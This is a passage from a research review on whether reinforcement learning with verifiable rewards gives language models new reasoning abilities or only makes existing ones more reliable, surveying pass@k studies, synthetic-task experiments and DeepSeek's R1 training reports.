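where x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t and T is the length of the answer. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the model finds the text. They took two AIME problems and 16 answers to each from both models. The base model found the trained model's answers about as predictable as the more predictable of its own. From this they infer that the reasoning was already in the base model's distribution.

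Two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it can miss a few decisive ones, as the token comparisons can. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one insight, expressed in a single token. The base model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000, while the trained model is almost certain of it. If the models agree on every other token, the base model is about 10,000 times less likely to write the answer, but its perplexity on that answer is less than 1% higher.

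Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from R1, and the resulting model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can pass on reasoning patterns that the base model lacked, whereas RLVR only makes the model more efficient at sampling patterns it already had.

### Two claims about base models

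Yue and colleagues' claim differs from the superficial alignment hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse. The hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is about how little tuning a base model needs and what that tuning teaches. Yue and colleagues address which answers a base model can produce at all, and their claim sets no limit on how much training may be needed to make those answers reliable.

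Either claim can hold without the other. The made-up warehouse labels never turned up in the samples, but the model learned them from only fifty examples, as the 2023 hypothesis predicts. That training also took the model beyond anything it had been seen to produce. Correct solutions to the number puzzles did turn up in the samples, but fine-tuning on worked solutions barely helped. This result fits the 2025 claim and goes against the 2023 prediction that a small set of examples is enough.

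The claims differ most clearly on distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning. If distillation gives a model new ways to reason, fine-tuning can teach much more than a format. So the study that revived the idea that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities also contains some of the better evidence against the idea that all post-training only elicits them. LIMO, by contrast, counts training on distilled solutions as elicitation.

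Large gains in reliability on the first attempt are consistent with both claims. Yue and colleagues can say that the base model's samples already contained the solutions, and Zhou and colleagues can say that the model already had the capability and tuning taught it to favour answers that use it.

### Checking the crossovers

Both sides of the dispute had assumed that the curves really cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested this on nine publicly released RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. A crossover counted only if the trained model was significantly ahead of the base model at some small k and significantly behind it at a larger one. Neighbouring points on a curve come from the same answers, so an apparent dip across many values of k may reflect a single chance result, and the test had to allow for this.

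At the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one of the nine models passed, and none did after a correction for testing so many. The result could depend on the limit. For one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the curves didn't cross with 8,000 tokens, seemed to cross with 16,000, and crossed significantly with 32,000. With the lowest limit, 30.6% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's, and an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong.

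Some crossovers remained. On 1,060 fresh problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell significantly behind their starting model, while two with 7 billion didn't. Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested each on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

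This contradicts the claim that base models always overtake RLVR models eventually. It doesn't show that RLVR models solve problems their base models can't, because noise may keep a real crossing of the curves from being statistically significant. The re-test of the four earlier models also didn't use Minerva, the benchmark on which Yue and colleagues reported the 9-point gap.

Yang also found that the losses are concentrated in a few problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. When a base model had solved a problem just once and the trained model could still solve it, the trained model usually did so several times as often. The whole deficit at large k came from the 2 to 3% of problems solved by the base model that the trained model never solved. On these problems,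 the trained model nearly always finished its answer but kept giving the same wrong one, which was often the base model's most common mistake.

The model may still be able to solve such a problem, but less often. If training lowers the success rate from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that this happens because training can commit the model to a common wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make the model better at most hard problems and much worse at a few.

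### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Large values of k also reward guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The starting model answered every problem correctly at least once in 8,192 attempts, but picking at random from those 30 answers would give a 98.7% chance of getting any given problem right within 128 attempts.

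AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would solve about 64% of the problems, which makes the base model's 23 out of 30 less impressive. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the curves for the 7-billion-parameter models still crossed after Yue and colleagues removed the 12 problems that looked guessable, and guessing can hardly produce a program that passes every test.

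Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting the problems that a model solves in at least a fixed share of its attempts. On problems unlike those in training, GRPO raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in at least 20% of attempts from 14.9% to 22.7%. The share it solved in at least 80% of attempts rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. These figures are a better guide to a model's usefulness, but they measure reliability, and nobody disputes that RLVR improves reliability.

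Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which keeps the pass@k formula but counts a solution as a success only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 judge each one three times, and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems themselves.

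They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. When the reasoning also had to be correct, DAPO-32B stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and the AMC23 competition because the base model soon found correct solutions too. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

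The stricter measure filters out correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. For example, one AIME problem involves a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals meet at the origin. The base model's solution treated the rhombus as a square, which the problem doesn't specify, and then placed the intersection of the diagonals on the hyperbola. Its final answer, 480, was still correct.

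Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. If 90% of sound solutions end in the right answer and only 10% of faulty ones do, sound solutions on average earn more than the group's mean reward and faulty ones earn less, so GRPO tends to make sound reasoning more likely. This is a reasonable explanation of why training favors sound reasoning, but it would apply equally to reasoning that the base model already produced sometimes.

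Their results contradict one claim by Yue and colleagues, that the base model covers at least as many hard problems by real reasoning, but do little to challenge the findings on the other three benchmarks. Even on AIME, a lead at K = 1,024 doesn't show that the base model would never catch up with more samples. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as errors, so it may reject sound reasoning when the base model skips steps. When Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves, they found sound ones to most of the hard AIME problems they checked, though those solutions came from a smaller model.

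### Longer training on more varied tasks

Another possible objection is that the models in the 2025 study had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. Liu and colleagues made this case in 2025 with ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper reports new reasoning patterns but acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

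Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL with its starting model on far more samples. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. These are some of their results on generated puzzles, in percentages of puzzles solved:

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts allowed | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
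| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |

Boxnet is better evidence than the graph puzzle that ProRL taught the model a new ability, because the starting model was still about 15 points behind after 16,384 attempts. On the graph puzzle, the gap depends on when the test stops. After 256 attempts, the starting model had solved 29% of the puzzles and ProRL had solved all of them, but the starting model was still improving quickly at 4,096 attempts and might well have solved the rest with more.

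On 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 and lost 62. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they tested, though both were small in the larger models.

They had to change how they read the answers to make the comparison fair. The starting model would write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker required only the right-hand side, while ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and generally used the required form. Under stricter scoring, part of ProRL's lead would have come from formatting.

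ProRL therefore contradicts the claim that RLVR never adds coverage, at least on a few kinds of puzzle that its starting model did badly on. It strengthens the finding for mathematics, since the losses appeared after much longer training. Because the starting model had already learned from R1, the comparison is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can add to a true base model.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning more directly with supervised learning by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with SFT and the other with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO copy scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the SFT copy scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO copy scored 55.2%, below the base model's 63.2%, while the SFT copy reached 66.9%. SFT matched or raised the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, and DAPO lowered it on four. Together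 with Yang's result, this supports what Yue and colleagues said about distillation.

### A curriculum with a teacher

The latest reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), combines the two methods. It starts from a limitation of GRPO, which has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a success only about 8% of the time, so the hardest problems contribute almost nothing to training.

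Their method has three steps, which they repeat three times:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it rarely or never solves.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that boundary, and the model trains on them with SFT.
3. GRPO then continues on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models and three benchmarks, this training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the original models left 538 cases unsolved after 256 attempts at each test problem. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the original models had solved.

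The study shows that post-training that includes reinforcement learning can widen coverage. But it doesn't compare the full method with training on the teacher's solutions alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues' claim is about RLVR without a teacher, and the study's result for ordinary RLVR agrees with it. The study would contradict them only if their claim covered any training that involves RLVR.

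Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, the same distilled model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition mathematics, here solves 15.2% of MATH-500 at the first attempt and none of AIME 2024. Something in the set-up, perhaps a tight limit on output length, must have lowered its scores, and part of the improvement may come from learning to work within that set-up. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more believable. Its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a combined gain of seven problems.

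The 2023 and 2025 claims also lead to different interpretations of this result. Each model was trained on between 60 and 103 teacher solutions. Cai and colleagues take the gain as evidence that training went beyond the base model. LIMA's reasoning implies that so few examples could only have brought out something the model already had.

### Limits of finite sampling

All these studies describe a problem as out of a model's reach when it fails some fixed number of times. That is weaker than it sounds. If the true success rate is s, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n, so after n failures the 95% upper limit on s is

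1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Cai and colleagues point out that this is about 1.2% for 256 failures. It is 0.037%, or roughly 1 in 2,700, for the 8,192 attempts in some of Wu and colleagues' tests.

Reinforcement learning can find successes that a test with 256 attempts misses. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, such a test will almost certainly record a failure. A training run that makes a million attempts at these problems will produce about a hundred successes and can reward every one. The trained model would then appear to have a new ability, although the ability began with successes that the base model produced by itself.

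More samples can't fully solve this, because a language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. In principle, the base model's distribution already contains every answer, right or wrong. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical k, but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a sensible practical standard, but it makes the boundary depend on how many samples are allowed. However, the usual settings include top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. If a solution needs one of those tokens, the model will never write it under these settings, however many samples are drawn.

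A success can also mislead, because the model may have guessed the answer by luck or the checker may have accepted a wrong one. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, it will accept at least one of 1,024 wrong answers about 64% of the time. Reading the solutions catches many such cases, but a sound solution that appears once in a thousand attempts could still come from either a weak ability or a lucky series of choices. To tell which, researchers need to know what the model had already learned, which requires controlling its pretraining data.

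## Controlled experiments with known pretraining data

Nobody can list everything an ordinary language model saw in pretraining. Even if the model never solves a problem, its training text may contain a method for solving it. This makes it hard to check whether an ability is "new" or "latent", so several groups have used artificial tasks where they control what the model learns before reinforcement learning (RL) begins.

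In some experiments, researchers train a small model from scratch on data they generated, so they know everything it was trained on. In others, they teach an existing model an invented task. This takes less compute and works with larger models, but the model also keeps whatever else it learned in pretraining.

### Combining known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses the string, so applying both turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit". The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then applied RL to problems that combined two functions, and tested the model on combinations of functions that it hadn't seen during RL.

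Accuracy on problems with three nested functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and with four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions barely helped with these problems. Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains only on its own correct answers, never got above 2.6% on three functions, even though it used the same two-function problems. With five functions, the RL model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues think the earlier result came from testing on tasks that base models could already do, so there was little need for RL to teach anything.

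The starting model is the weak point. Llama was pretrained on a great deal of code, where nested function calls are common. Before RL, the researchers also fine-tuned it on about 116,000 single-function examples, after which its usual mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting. The fine-tuning may have suppressed an ability that RL then restored.

The finding that RL on separate skills doesn't teach models to combine them is better supported, because other studies have found it too. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on two maths skills separately nearly always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations, such as one insertion into a list, with RL on sequences of operations. Training on single operations barely improved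 accuracy on sequences of mixed operations. Training on sequences did improve it, and generally maintained or improved accuracy on single operations.

### A grammar with no shortcuts in it

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a 12-layer model from scratch so that they knew what its training data contained. They invented a grammar with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three strings it can expand into, and each of those strings can contract back into the letter. They pretrained the model on random chains of these rewrites, with one rewrite per line and no goal.

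In the RL stage, the model gets a word and a target letter, and has to reduce the word to that letter. From "ndiq" to "a" takes three contractions:

1. "nd" becomes "q", which gives "qiq".
2. "iq" becomes "s", which gives "qs".
3. "qs" becomes "a".

The model has only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one contraction at a time, so it has to skip steps. It can collapse contractions that depend on each other into one step, which the researchers call a macro, for instance by going straight from "qiq" to "a". It can also do independent contractions together, for instance by going from "ndiq" to "qs". Neither kind of shortcut appears in the pretraining data.

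On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. RL first made the single contractions more reliable. The model then began to produce valid shortcuts, and over time it settled on a stable set that it reused. The improvement presumably began on the easier problems, where single contractions were enough to earn a reward.

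Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved the model early and then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts. The reward checks only the format and the final letter, so an answer can contain an illegal rewrite and still succeed, and rejection fine-tuning copies the illegal rewrite along with the rest. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose it samples G answers to a problem, of which n succeed, and a certain pattern occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside clipping and some other details, GRPO makes the pattern more likely if

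k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If two answers out of four succeed and an illegal rewrite occurs in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it.

This is the clearest case so far of RL producing something that pretraining didn't contain. But the pretrained model's score of zero depends heavily on the token limit. A model that works one step at a time can't finish a long problem in 256 tokens, however well it knows the rules. RL taught the model a new procedure that uses fewer tokens, which is different from teaching it to solve problems it couldn't have solved without a token limit.

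### The same experiment with Boolean circuits

To see whether a larger model does the same, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. For example, the circuit A ⊕ (B ⊕ B), where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", reduces to A because B ⊕ B is always false (0). Working step by step, the model would first replace B ⊕ B with 0 and then simplify A ⊕ 0 to A, while a macro does both at once. The researchers gave the gates meaningless names, taught the model by supervised fine-tuning to eliminate one gate at a time, and then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens.

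Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit without shortcuts, so it had learned the basic steps well. It rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Each of those solutions used at least one valid macro, and a program checked that every step was correct.

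The researchers also counted how often the model used each macro correctly on circuits where it applied. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", while X and Y can be any expression.

| Macro | Required during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

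The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. The model also extended what it had learned to a third macro that training never required. All three macros rely on a part of the expression that is always true or always false. The fourth macro works differently, and the model never used it, so the transfer was fairly narrow.

This experiment also doesn't control the pretraining data. Qwen3-4B has almost certainly seen Boolean algebra, and its laws still apply when the gates have odd names. But the fourth rule is in any textbook on the subject, so if RL had simply reminded the model of laws it already knew, one might have expected that rule to appear too. Its absence is only weak evidence against that explanation, because RL gave the model no particular reason to use the rule.

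### What pretraining has to supply

In the grammar, Abdulsalam and colleagues could also change the pretraining data and repeat the experiment. They varied a weight, ρ, on contractions. When a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the next step in the pretraining chain is a contraction with probability

ρ / (3 + ρ)

which is 1/4 for ρ = 1 and 4/7 for ρ = 4. With a low ρ, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. With a higher ρ, shortcuts appeared sooner and more often.

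A higher ρ puts more contractions into the data and also makes them more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers built another training set with as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer of them in a row. RL on the model trained on this set went about as badly as at ρ = 1. So for RL to work well, the pretraining data had to contain contractions in sequence, not just many examples of each one, even though those sequences were short, aimless and contained no shortcuts.

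Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with arithmetic. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each requiring two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were correct, which ruled out lucky guesses. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths.

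On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 was close to zero. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was less useful because the model hardly ever earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds to a model's abilities when it trains on problems at the model's "edge of competence", which the model usually fails but sometimes gets right.

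They argue that this reconciles the two sides, and it fits most of the evidence. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles its starting model did badly on. But a success rate "close to zero" in 128 attempts does not rule out rare successes, and the same is true with large models.

Another of their experiments measured how much pretraining on a setting is enough for RL to work there. The same calculation can be written as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting and at most a small amount of two-operation problems in another, then applied RL to both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL didn't help there. At 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, the model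 learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

Taken alone, this result suggests that RL needs only the simplest building blocks, whereas the grammar results suggest that building blocks aren't enough. The two are compatible because the arithmetic model had already been trained on long chains of operations in the other setting, so it could string steps together and lacked only the new vocabulary. The matched model in the grammar experiment had been trained on all the steps, but seldom on several contractions in a row.

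Zhang and colleagues also compared RL with mid-training, the late phase of pretraining on selected data. Both used problems with 11 to 14 operations and the same amount of computation. On problems of that length, spending most of the computation on mid-training and a little on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy. On longer problems, spending most of it on RL after some mid-training worked better, and beat RL alone by 10.8%. Developers can often teach the same material at either stage, so they partly decide whether a model acquires an ability in pretraining or in RL.

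### Mastered components and missing solutions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether RL creates abilities without saying what the base model can do beforehand. Qu proposes to measure two things for each task:

- **Full-solution support** is how likely the model is to produce a complete correct solution within the number of attempts that training can afford.
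- **Primitive coverage** is how reliably it carries out each component skill when told exactly which one to apply. The score is that of the weakest skill, so a task with four skills at 99% and one at 20% has a coverage of 20%.

These two measures define three regimes. A model is in the *amplification* regime if both are high, and RL can then make its successes more frequent. It is *composition-limited* if it has the component skills but almost never produces a full solution, and it then needs examples of how to combine them. It is *acquisition-limited* if both are low, and it then has to learn a missing skill first. When a model produces full solutions but seems to lack the component skills, Qu suspects the measurement, because the model may be solving the task in a different way or the tests of single skills may be faulty.

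To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 47190 into 71904 and then 01904. Each problem combines two to four operations. Qu taught three small models different parts of this task by supervised fine-tuning, then gave them all the same GRPO training. The table shows their first-attempt accuracy (%) before and after GRPO.

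| Taught before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

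The third row is the main result. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when doing them separately, but two learned nothing from GRPO because they never produced a complete solution that it could reward. A hundred combined examples were enough for a model to learn from GRPO.

Gemma is the exception. Before GRPO, it failed all 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO raised its accuracy to nearly 48%, apparently by building on a few successes like these. This may also be why RL worked for Yuan and colleagues without any worked examples of combined functions, since their model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, which gave RL plenty to build on.

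The theory has trouble explaining the second row. These models had seen G only inside combined problems and scored 0% or 1% when asked to perform it alone, but GRPO still improved them a good deal. So the test of single skills missed something the models could do. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support doesn't. For now, the model's success rate on the problems it is about to train on is a more useful measure.

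### A method that RL never found

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether RL can discover a method that nobody taught the model. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols for the numbers. Each problem has a list of operations, and the model is given either the starting value and must find the result, or the result and must find the starting value. Working forwards through the operations suits the first kind of problem, and working backwards from the end suits the second.

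Researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions only, on backward solutions only, or on a mixture. All of them then scored about 80% on problems with two to five operations. After RL on problems with six to nine operations, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the models trained on both reached at least 95%. Most of that gain came from learning which method to use on which problem. The models taught one method never found the other, and the researchers saw no new patterns of reasoning emerge from RL.

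The models scored equally well before RL began, so this is good evidence that test scores can miss differences that matter for RL. It is weaker evidence that RL can't find new methods, because the researchers ran RL for at most 1,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Qwen's pretraining data surely included examples of people working backwards through a problem, but twenty passes over 2,048 solutions of a single kind may have made the model very unlikely to try anything else during RL.

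### Chess from pretraining to RL

Most of these tasks are tiny. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, which is much richer but still easy to check. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. They removed every game containing a puzzle position, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

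Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts the moves in unseen games, turned out to be a very good guide to the model's puzzle score after RL. The rank correlation was −0.93 with little RL and −0.99 with a lot. (A perfect −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score.) They fitted the scores with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R is first-attempt accuracy after RL, L is the pretraining loss, C is the computation spent on RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. For a given model, each tenfold increase in RL computation adds the same amount, g, to the score. That amount depends on the number of parameters N and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens T. Better pretraining therefore gives a model a higher score at a given amount of RL, and more pretraining data also makes it improve faster. The formula holds only over the range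 they tested, since accuracy can't rise for ever.

Models with lower pretraining loss also did better before RL (rank correlation −0.92), so this is partly because models that were stronger before RL stayed stronger after it. The correlation doesn't show whether RL taught the models anything.

Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could estimate how much probability the model gave to each one before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often either raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, or strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred and left the correct one out of the top three.

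That mixture helps explain why first-attempt accuracy can rise while pass@16 doesn't consistently improve. It resembles what Yang found in mathematics, where RL made a few problems much harder for the model. The mixture also counts against the idea that RL only sharpens a model's existing preferences. Raising move probabilities to the same power, as Karan and Du did with whole answers, reproduced the effect of RL only moderately well.

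But Shen and colleagues use the term "nearly absent" loosely when they describe the correct moves on hard puzzles before RL. A move with a probability of 4% has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. Yue and colleagues would say that such a move was well within the starting model's capabilities.

### What counts as new

All these studies find that the result of RL depends on what the model learned beforehand. They disagree about whether RL then adds anything new, in large part because they define "new" differently.

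Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. By that definition, learning to nest functions counts as a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw their model get better at chaining steps, but they class this as improving a strategy it already had. They would count only a different kind of reasoning as new, such as working backwards when the model had learned only to work forwards. Zhang and colleagues count any rise in pass@128, and Abdulsalam and colleagues look for a valid step that the pretraining data never contained.

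Most people would say that a child who can add and knows the times tables still learns something new in learning long multiplication, even though every step is familiar. By that standard, the grammar experiment shows that RL can teach, and a strict claim that *all* of a model's capabilities come from pretraining is false. Someone who holds the elicitation view can reply that every ingredient came from pretraining, and that RL failed when the researchers removed the runs of contractions. Both descriptions are accurate, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to give credit for the ingredients or for combining them.

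A more practical question is whether someone could have found the procedure in the base model without training it. For the hardest grammar problems, 1,024 attempts weren't enough, though they might well have been enough for Gemma's digit strings.

### From small tasks to large models

Synthetic experiments can show that something is possible, but they are much less useful for showing how often it happens in a model like GPT-6, and their designs make certain results more likely. To study how RL combines skills, researchers teach a model the individual skills but withhold examples that combine them. A large model trained on web text has read about adding fractions and solving equations, and it has also read millions of problems that need both. In well-covered subjects like school mathematics, RL probably has less left to combine than it does in these experiments.

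However, no amount of text can cover every combination of skills. A thousand component skills make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A model working on a long, unusual task may need combinations that nobody has written down, and for such tasks the synthetic results could be a better guide than benchmarks.

Real skills are also harder to divide into components. The digit-string task has exactly two operations, and a program can check every step, but it is hard to say what the components of a good proof are or whether a model has mastered them. Shen and colleagues warn that their numbers shouldn't be taken as predictions for language models, because chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, exact answers and no need for world knowledge.

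A few studies have tried to close the gap. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and applied RL to 14 versions saved along the way. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports applying RL to partly pretrained models. RL could raise pass@k, but did so reliably only when the model was large enough and its pretraining data had given it enough to build on. On realistic tool-use tests, He and colleagues found early signs that practice on single calls doesn't carry over to whole sequences of calls.

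These results make it more plausible that the dependence on pretraining holds for ordinary language models. They give less support to the claim that RL builds new procedures, because supporting it requires proof that a procedure was absent to begin with. Researchers know how they generated every line in the grammar, but a search for an exact solution in trillions of tokens of web text could find nothing even if the same idea is there in other words.

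## Reports from developers of large reasoning models

Developers have pretraining data, unreleased base models and records of each run that outsiders lack. But they seldom run experiments to test whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or elicits existing ones, since a company mostly wants to know whether the finished model is better. They also publish only part of what they know.

### DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero

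DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed account of its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They applied RL, using GRPO, with no SFT first. They prompted the model to reason and then answer, in marked sections, but did not tell it how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right layout. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 steps.

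The researchers called the result R1-Zero. During training, its first-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote over several answers raised the final score to 86.7%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to recheck steps and try other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. An intermediate version stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and wrote that this was "an aha moment I can flag here".

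DeepSeek's researchers skipped SFT because they thought unrestricted RL would better encourage "novel reasoning capabilities". But they conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation unlock it. In an appendix, they add that V3-Base's pretraining data contained a great deal of written-out reasoning, so the model could produce plausible solutions and RL could pick out the good ones. Yue and colleagues concluded something similar from repeated sampling.

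The starting score of 15.6% doesn't show which description is better, because it is an average that could arise in different ways. If V3-Base solved each AIME problem in 15.6% of attempts, it would have about a 93% chance of solving a given problem within 16 attempts. If it always solved the same four or five problems and never the other 25, then after RL it was solving problems it had never solved before.

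DeepSeek's main model, R1, went through several more stages. The table gives scores in per cent. "Dev" marks an intermediate version.

| Model | Latest training | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on the base model, thousands of examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
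| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
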